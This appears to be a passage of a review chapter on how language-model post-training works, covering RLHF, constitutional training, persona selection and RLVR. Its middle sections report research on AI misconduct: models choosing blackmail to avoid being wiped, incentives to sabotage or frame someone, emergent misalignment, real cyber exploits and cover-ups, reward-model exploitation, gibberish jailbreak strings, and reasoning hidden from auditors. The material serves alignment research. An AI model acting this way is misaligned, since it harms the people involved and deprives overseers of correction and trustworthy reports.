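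Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, whereas some methods that bring a model close to a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. So they attribute RLHF's success to the target distribution, not to reward maximisation.

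This interpretation brings RLHF closer to pretraining, which also minimises a KL divergence from a target, the distribution of the training text. It also provides the best version of the claim that an RLHF model still only predicts, which is that the model predicts what the reference model would have written, given that the reply was accepted. That is exactly true of the ideal policy. But the standards for acceptance come from human judgements that the pretraining text didn't contain, and the model has to anticipate whether a reply will be accepted while it is still writing it. Calling the result prediction is defensible only if "prediction" covers more than estimating how existing text continues.

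### Where practice departs from the formula

Real training doesn't reach π*, partly because the reward model only approximates what people want. Korbak and colleagues note that language models can find and exploit responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Fully optimizing a flawed reward would produce more of these responses, so developers have good reason to stop early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. In one comparison, training with the penalty led to a higher reward-model score at the same distance, but no higher true reward.

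The penalty also averages only over responses that the trained model writes, so it leaves out responses that the model has stopped writing. Suppose a reference model gives two good answers equally often, and training leaves only one of them. The penalised divergence, known as reverse KL, is only 0.69, while the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses, is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both during reinforcement learning. Increasing β sharply reduced the reverse divergence, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly, a sign that the model had dropped some of the reference model's ways of reasoning.

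This matters most when a network can't represent π* exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that only mark an answer as right or wrong. The ideal policy would remove the wrong answers and keep the right ones in their original proportions. A network that can't represent this policy has to trade accuracy against closeness to the base model, and a small β gives accuracy more weight. A policy that repeats a few safe answers can then score higher on the training objective than a more varied one that makes occasional mistakes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to reward maximisation itself. The KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it.

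Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why, in one large RLHF project, average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The formula allows for both small and very large changes, so only experiments can show how much post-training adds. The debate began with supervised fine-tuning. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which was enough to make it follow instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all of its "knowledge and capabilities" from pretraining, and that later training mainly selects a format for talking to people.

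Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues supported the hypothesis by comparing the token probabilities of base and tuned models. The tokens whose probabilities shifted were mainly stylistic, according to a summary in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Lin and colleagues also got a base model to follow instructions with a carefully designed prompt, without changing its weights.

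However, counting shifted tokens can understate a change. On the star-shaped graphs described earlier, a model that guesses and a model that solves the puzzle differ only in how they choose the first step, which determines every later token. A correct method could therefore differ from a failed one by a single token in a long answer. Experiments that replace individual tokens test this more directly.

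Zhao and colleagues studied how SFT changes the internals of Mistral-7B and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the similarity between internal representations before and after SFT stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer, which fits the idea of a surface adjustment. But when they trained only some of the layers in OLMo2-7B, training the middle ones worked best. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, reached 37.5%, compared with 28% when they spread the same kind of update over all layers. Training only the top or bottom fifth of the layers gave worse results. The layers that SFT changes most are therefore not necessarily the ones where training improves ability most.

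Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the claim that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for maths, coding, instruction-following and questions that require several facts. Scores kept rising roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in examples multiplied the score by about the same factor. This trend held up to 15,000 examples, the most they tested, but it can't continue indefinitely because the maximum score is 100%.

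The most revealing comparison used two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on 1,000 examples of general conversation from LIMA and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself, GSM8K maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems, and the maths version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses side by side, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24% of the time. The early evidence for LIMA's success came from this kind of comparison, which can reward a pleasant style even when the answers are wrong.

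Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall with more data. They take this as evidence that post-training improves reasoning. The result rules out the idea that the gains come only from learning the answer format, but it doesn't show whether the models learned new methods or began to use existing ones more reliably, because the base models weren't given many attempts at each problem.

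### The shortest program that does the job

This dispute arose partly because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both words with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task at a given level of performance as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to handle language as well as arithmetic. A program that can call on a pretrained model may need to be only a little longer than a prompt. In this version, the hypothesis is that with access to a pretrained model, short programs can do many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

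No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones, which gives an upper limit on the shortest program's length. Their programs contained a prompt, training examples, or a small set of extra weights. They compressed the prompts and examples using the language model's predictions. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so text that the model predicts well adds little to the program's length.

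The programs were short. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. Instruction-following needed longer programs, and the best results took slightly over 1.25 megabytes.

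Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints from different stages of training. Their best program for a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B solved 1.1% of the maths problems, and their best for the pretrained model solved 67.6%. The pretrained model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score. After post-training, increasing the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. The contrast was more extreme for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Before post-training, its maths score stopped improving only when the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself.

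They conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. The results for SmolLM3 suggest that post-training does more than this. After post-training, the best score they could get rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction-following. If post-training only made existing performance easier to reach, a long enough program should have closed those gaps. They found none that did, though their search may have missed better programs.

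The comparison may give post-training too much credit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data for both model families included training material for these maths and instruction tests. They also mostly used pretrained checkpoints from the end of the first training stage, before midtraining. Olmo 3's own results showed that midtraining greatly improves mathematics, so some of the apparent effect of post-training may come from midtraining.

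The new definition reconciles much of the earlier evidence. A short program can get a model most of the way to good performance, as LIMA suggested, while the last improvements take far more information, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. But a program's length doesn't measure how hard it is to find. A six-digit code is short, yet someone without it may need a million attempts to open a safe. Likewise, a small amount of information could turn a pretrained model into a good mathematician, but finding that information could still require long and expensive training.

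### Generalisation and diversity

Most of these tests used SFT. To find out what RLHF adds, Kirk and colleagues compared three methods on the same kind of starting model: SFT alone, RLHF, and best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Best-of-16 is a useful control because it changes no weights, so any improvement comes from choosing among responses the SFT model already writes.

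GPT-4 judged best-of-16 summaries better than RLHF summaries, and RLHF summaries better than SFT summaries, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which none of the models had trained on. Selecting the best of several sampled summaries could therefore account for the whole benefit of RLHF on this task. Quality dropped by about the same amount from Reddit to news for all three methods, so RLHF produced better summaries than SFT but was not especially good at generalising.

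In instruction-following, by contrast, RLHF beat best-of-16 on every test set. Its advantage in generalisation was clearest on the least familiar set, where each prompt contained several steps that often built on one another. RLHF may have taught the model something new there, or it may equally have made good responses common that the SFT model wrote less than once in 16 tries. Comparing RLHF with the best of hundreds or thousands of SFT attempts would help to separate these explanations.

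Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that the gap between performance on training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Halving the gap would take four times as much data. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the training data covers those features well, so it doesn't explain success on new kinds of prompts.

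RLHF's gains came with a loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and found that the RLHF model's were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, which counted how often summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no clear difference. Summaries of different posts also resembled one another slightly more after RLHF. The reward model alone doesn't explain this, because best-of-16 used the same reward model and kept at least as much variety across posts as SFT in wording and meaning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect diversity differently, depending on whether researchers measure the spread of token probabilities or the variety of finished responses.

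According to the formula for π*, a larger KL penalty should keep the model closer to the reference and preserve more variety. Kirk and colleagues found that a larger penalty lowered performance, as expected, but also lowered the variety of responses to the same prompt. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports the expected pattern on path-finding tasks, where diversity kept falling without a penalty, and adding one preserved some of it but lowered training accuracy. The tasks and models in the two studies are too different to show which result is more typical. Either way, the formula for the ideal model does not reliably predict how much variety a real RLHF model will keep.

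The loss may also serve a purpose. Li and colleagues found that RLHF models were highly confident only on their own writing, and spread their probabilities slightly more widely than base models did on text by people. When the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used equally varied wording, the RLHF models still returned to the same long phrases in the same order, with freer text in between. Li and colleagues suggest that these phrases act as an outline, and that a model needs to be able to predict its own later words to keep a long answer coherent. They also found that an RLHF model's internal activity predicted its next few tokens better than a base model's did. But text that keeps returning to the same phrases is easier to predict whether or not the model planned it, so an outline and a narrower range of output explain this result equally well.

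## Training on written principles

RLHF relies on tens of thousands of human comparisons, and nobody can read them all and summarise what a model learns from them. A developer can instead write down the intended standards and have a language model apply them. This method, called constitutional training, needs fewer human labels. Because the standards are written down, researchers can also test whether a model follows them in situations that its training never covered.

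### Sixteen principles in place of harm labels

Anthropic, which makes Claude, developed the original method. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to make a helpful model harmless without any human labels for harm. They started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these, and a model wrote the rest. When one prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking the wifi for those reasons.

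Each prompt went through four rounds of criticism and revision, each using one of 16 principles chosen at random. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. This step is SFT, so it still trains the model to predict the next token, in text that another model has corrected. It also makes harmless answers common enough for reinforcement learning to reward them in the next stage.

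In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, a principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The text ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers take the probabilities the feedback model gives to A and B. They rescale these to sum to 1, so 0.6 and 0.2 would become 0.75 and 0.25. They then train a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the rest works as in RLHF.

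In the main experiments, the feedback model was a pretrained model with no post-training, so the signal that moves the policy away from likely text comes from a next-token predictor. The base model could already judge what counts as harmful, and the principles specified when to use that judgement. Bai and colleagues also found that using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness score. For the largest models, asking directly for a revision, without a criticism first, made no noticeable difference. Both results make sense if the model could already recognise harm in general and needed little more than an instruction to do so. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' terms, the 16 sentences are a very short program, which works only because a pretrained model can interpret it.

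Having the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing made it more accurate on 438 test comparisons, but also nearly certain of every verdict. The researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the trained model learned to give more extreme answers. Some models that were trained too much became harsh, or told people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

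In open-ended conversations, the constitutional models almost never gave evasive refusals, and crowdworkers judged them more harmless than models trained on human harm labels. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the constitutional models, because the older human labels had probably rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers comparing the finished models were told to prefer answers that explained the objection.

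### From rules to documents, stories and advice

The conversations in that evaluation resembled the training prompts, so the results don't show whether the models had learned the principles or only how to handle that kind of prompt. In situations unlike the training prompts, a model that had learned the principles should apply them, while one that had learned only to handle similar prompts should behave much as it did before the training.

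Suppose a model has been trained on refusals to help people break into computers. Refusing to help with pickpocketing would require little generalization. Leaving a colleague's private email unread while tidying an office server would require much more, because nobody has made a harmful request and the model has to detect the problem while doing something else.

In January 2026, Anthropic released an updated constitution for Claude. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes it as a bet on training models to reason about values instead of only following guardrails. *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and conduct Anthropic intends for Claude, and is written mainly for Claude to read. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts from its training text.

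To train a model on a constitution, developers can generate articles, podcast transcripts and essays that discuss it, stories in which an AI behaves as it recommends, or conversations in which an assistant gives carefully reasoned advice. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a related method, "model spec midtraining", which teaches a model the contents of its written specification so that later alignment training generalises better. Training on documents, stories or sample conversations is ordinary next-token prediction on new text.

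### Advice to others and a temptation to blackmail

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested these methods on a failure that Anthropic had found in its own models. In one fictional dilemma, a model reads company emails and learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can threaten to expose the affair unless he calls off the wipe. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*. In other dilemmas, models had an incentive to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

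Kutasov and colleagues traced the failure to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools such as email. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs in the fiction in its pretraining data. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

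Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Pretraining for both had finished before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so neither could have read about them. For Sonnet 4, the researchers compared several sets of example conversations and averaged the rate of misconduct over the three kinds of dilemma:

| Training text added | Approximate size | Misconduct |
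|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas much like the test, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same dilemmas and reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The drop from 22% to 15% is surprisingly small, because the model had trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting almost the same temptation. To get better examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, then removed the instructions before training. The model behaved the same way in the new examples, but its responses now discussed its values and obligations. After training on these examples, misconduct fell to 3%.

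In the advice conversations, the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, an electricity grid engineer asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval, since attacks are moving faster than staff can respond. The assistant won't choose a threshold, but suggests speeding up approvals and automating only the defensive steps that are easy to reverse.

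In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without that step, training on the advice left misconduct at 19%, barely below the rate with no added training. The effect of this rewriting is compatible with the 2022 finding that criticism made little difference, because Bai and colleagues left the criticisms out of the training text, whereas Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on answers that contained the reasons.

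An automated audit also covered a broader range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct on the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The pattern was similar in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

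By the test above, training on the dilemmas mostly taught the model specific cases, while training on the advice taught something closer to a principle. But the advice was more similar to the evaluation than its format suggests. When the researchers had Claude generate it, they said they were worried about an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and they kept conversations about people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The model still had to apply what it learned from advising others to its own actions, but the lesson concerned the same kind of wrongdoing. The researchers also tried many datasets and measured them on the same dilemmas, so some of the advantage on those dilemmas could come from selecting the dataset that scored best. This concern applies less to the audit result.

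The stories were less like the test. Many showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations, setting boundaries or coping with criticism, and none were specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A larger collection of constitutional documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in models trained from a base model. In a related experiment, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

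A model might also memorise a constitution without adopting it. The researchers offer evidence against this: models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve both recall and conduct without one causing the other.

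They also prepared four versions of a smaller model in different ways, then trained them all with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead. In another experiment, adding descriptions of tools to the reinforcement learning prompts made models improve faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

### "Often generalizes poorly"

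In December 2026, seven months after those results appeared, Lindsey (2026) gave a much less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned incidents in which Claude and other AI systems carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

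The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey describes what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues describe the best methods they found after several that worked badly. Their attempt to train on test-like dilemmas, for example, generalised poorly. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on fictional dilemmas, but a model with that score could still misbehave on real websites.

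Such scores may also become harder to interpret. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Auditors who read only what a model writes could therefore miss more of what led to its actions.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In this study, AI agents designed training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These results show that a fix for deception can also work in new tests of deception, but Lindsey's concern also covers conduct that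 nobody has yet thought to measure.

### When narrow training changes everything

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then produced text expressing a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and training on incorrect answers to medical questions can also produce it.

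Narrow training can also generalize in ways that aren't malicious. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model that was trained on archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The kind of person who would use those names connects the two, since the names themselves don't imply a number of states.

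Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that this is how post-training works in general. During pretraining, a model has to predict the words of scientists, forum users, villains and fictional robots, so it learns to imitate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(response | prompt, character)

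Suppose a model initially assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 2% to it being a saboteur. On an ordinary request, the careful programmer writes insecure code 5% of the time and the saboteur 50%. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer raises the probability of the saboteur to 17%, two raise it to 67% and three to 95%. A saboteur might well want to harm people in other ways, so the change affects the model's answers on every subject.

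If the user instead asks for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the answer is no evidence of bad intentions and the probability of the saboteur stays at 2%. Experiments support this prediction. When researchers added an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts, a model trained on the same code did not become broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and its success is hard to explain if the code itself causes the misalignment. Training need not follow Bayes' rule exactly for the rule to predict the direction of the effect.

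### Selecting a character or building one

If post-training selects among characters the model learned in pretraining, the effects of narrow training should follow associations in the pretraining text. A few examples could have wide effects, and the internal patterns behind the new behaviour should already exist in the base model. Changing the characters in the pretraining text should also change the result of later training. If post-training instead builds something new, its effects should depend more on which behaviour the training rewarded than on what sort of person would behave that way. Researchers should also find important internal patterns with no counterpart in the base model, and conduct that resembles no human or fictional character.

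Several studies that Marks and colleagues review support selection. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. The pattern strengthened during the narrow training and was also active on pretraining quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it increased the misconduct and suppressing it reduced the misconduct, so it was a cause of the behaviour. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters and places it close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists in the base versions of those models. When Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to pretraining data, the finished assistants behaved better, and when they added more descriptions of badly behaved AIs, the assistants behaved worse.

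The idea that a model draws on whatever it knows about a character helps explain why training on documents can change how it behaves. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, without any examples of it doing so. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Learning facts about Claude from an essay could likewise influence how a model behaves as Claude.

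Some model behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself. Certain strings of near-gibberish can make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a model trying to portray the Assistant and failing. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic slips, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a failed portrayal. They also acknowledge that researchers may recognise patterns carried over from pretraining more easily than new ones, so current methods could overlook what post-training builds.

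The two explanations can also be true of different stages of training. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character, with traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off or modified. Anthropic teaches the model this character through next-token prediction on documents and stories, and reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to adopt it.

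This makes it harder to test whether a model has learned a principle. A model trained on thoughtful advice might refuse to blackmail Kyle because it has learned a principle about oversight, or because the advice made it play a more decent character who would never blackmail anyone. Either would carry over to new situations. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases where the constitution asks for something that an ordinary good person in a story would not do.

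One result suggests that current training only partly succeeds in giving models a new character. Kutasov and colleagues asked models trained on the constitution what Claude thinks about various questions and then what they themselves think, and the answers differed. The gap remained when the researchers added high-quality examples of the intended answers, and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

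## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Human ratings and written principles both rest on somebody's judgement of a response. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the last stage of Olmo 3's training, a program scores each response instead, usually giving 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The program does not check how the model reached its answer, so the model can find methods that no example showed it. Reinforcement learning had already discovered new strategies in Go and video games, and many researchers expected it to do the same for language models.

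### From marks to token probabilities

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, often eight, and a program marks them. GRPO then converts each mark into an advantage:

advantage = (mark − mean mark of the group) / standard deviation of the group's marks

Suppose two of the eight solutions are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct solutions and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. Rare successes have the most influence, so if only one solution in eight is correct, its advantage rises to 2.65. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, needs a separate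 network to estimate how well a response is likely to score. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average instead. It keeps PPO's limit on how much a single update can change any token's probability.

Every token in a solution shares the same advantage, so one slip after nine good steps lowers the probability of all ten, and a lucky guess raises the probability of the bad reasoning before it. But over many samples, good reasoning still tends to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's solutions reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the unsound half reach it 20% of the time. The average mark is 0.55, so sound solutions have an average advantage of about 0.70 and unsound ones about −0.70. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that if pretraining has made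 sound reasoning more likely than unsound reasoning to end in the right answer, GRPO makes sound reasoning more common, even though nobody marks the reasoning.

When all eight solutions are wrong, the mean is zero and so is every advantage. The problem then has no effect on training, apart from any KL penalty. The same happens when all eight are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group of G solutions contains both kinds, where p is the model's success rate on the problem:

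P(mixed group) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

GRPO gets a training signal from a problem only when a group of sampled answers includes both correct and incorrect ones. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance of this in a group of eight is 99% when p is 0.5, 15% when p is 0.02, and 0.08% when p is one in 10,000. The model therefore learns least from the problems it almost never solves, which are the ones that would most extend its abilities.

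The ideal policy under a KL penalty also leaves very rare answers rare. With marks of 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, a 2% success rate would rise to 99.8%, but a rate of one in a billion would rise only to about one in 45,000.

On any single problem, RLVR can only sharpen what a base model already does. But all problems share the same network, so training on problems that a model sometimes solves could change how it handles problems that it never solves. Testing this requires a way to measure which problems a model can solve at all.

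### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the usual measure, but drawing exactly k solutions per problem gives a noisy estimate of it. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct solution. With 10 solutions, 2 of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of those contain no correct solution. The estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. A model's score on a test is the average of these estimates over all the test's problems.

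Pass@k can rank two models differently depending on k. Suppose model A solves each problem with probability 0.02 on each attempt, while model B solves half of the problems with probability 0.6 and never solves the rest. Model B scores higher at k = 1, but model A scores higher once k reaches 35.

| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
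| 256 | 99% | 50% |

Model B is better for someone who wants one answer, while model A is better for someone with a program that can check hundreds of answers. If B is A after training, then training has made half of the problems much easier to solve and left the model unable to solve the other half.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossover on all the tests they used. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR on mathematics. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems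 than its trained version at k = 128. The pattern was similar in programming and mathematics with diagrams.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems, and tracked its scores on 821 new problems from the same source:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
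| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Much of the fall in pass@256, which Yue and colleagues present as a reduction in the model's reasoning boundary, looks like the result of training too long on too few problems. The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. After that, the model mainly got better at its 2,000 training problems, while the range of other problems it could solve shrank. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms left pass@256 between 67.0 and 69.7, some above and some below the base model's score.

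The lists of solved problems give more direct evidence of sharpening. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Among about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

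Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model would have written the same solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, which is low when a model predicts a text well. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions was about as low as on the most typical of its own. This test used only two problems, and an average can hide an unlikely token that the solution depends on. One token with a probability of one in a thousand would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 0.7%, yet the base model would almost never choose that token.

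The narrowing may occur because trained models give less varied answers. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it did slightly better at large k but still fell behind the base model. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is the opposite of what the ideal-policy formula suggests, but it resembles what Kirk and colleagues found with RLHF. Sampling 32 solutions per problem instead of 8 during training helped a little.

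Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above the base model at every k. Distillation is SFT, so in this comparison, next-token prediction on another model's text extended the model's range. But DeepSeek-R1 had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, starting from a different base model. The result shows that a small model can learn solutions it wasn't finding, but not whether pretraining or reinforcement learning first produced them in the teacher.

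Most of this evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models, some of which improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. None of the models has more than 32 billion parameters, and the training runs were short compared with those of commercial developers.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64% chance of including the right answer. A high pass@1024 on AIME could therefore reflect guessing. This would favour base models, which have more room to improve with more attempts.

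Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the base model's success. They removed the AIME problems that the base model occasionally got right when it answered without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and the curves still crossed. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved seven of these, five with at least one valid argument, one with none, and one that was unclear. The trained model had solved six, four of them with at least one valid argument. On grade-school problems, nearly all the rare successes of both models included a valid solution. These checks show that base models find valid solutions to hard problems, but the difference between five and four is too small to rank the models.

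Wen and colleagues checked the reasoning on a larger scale. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. They used a separate 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge each solution several times. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are right.

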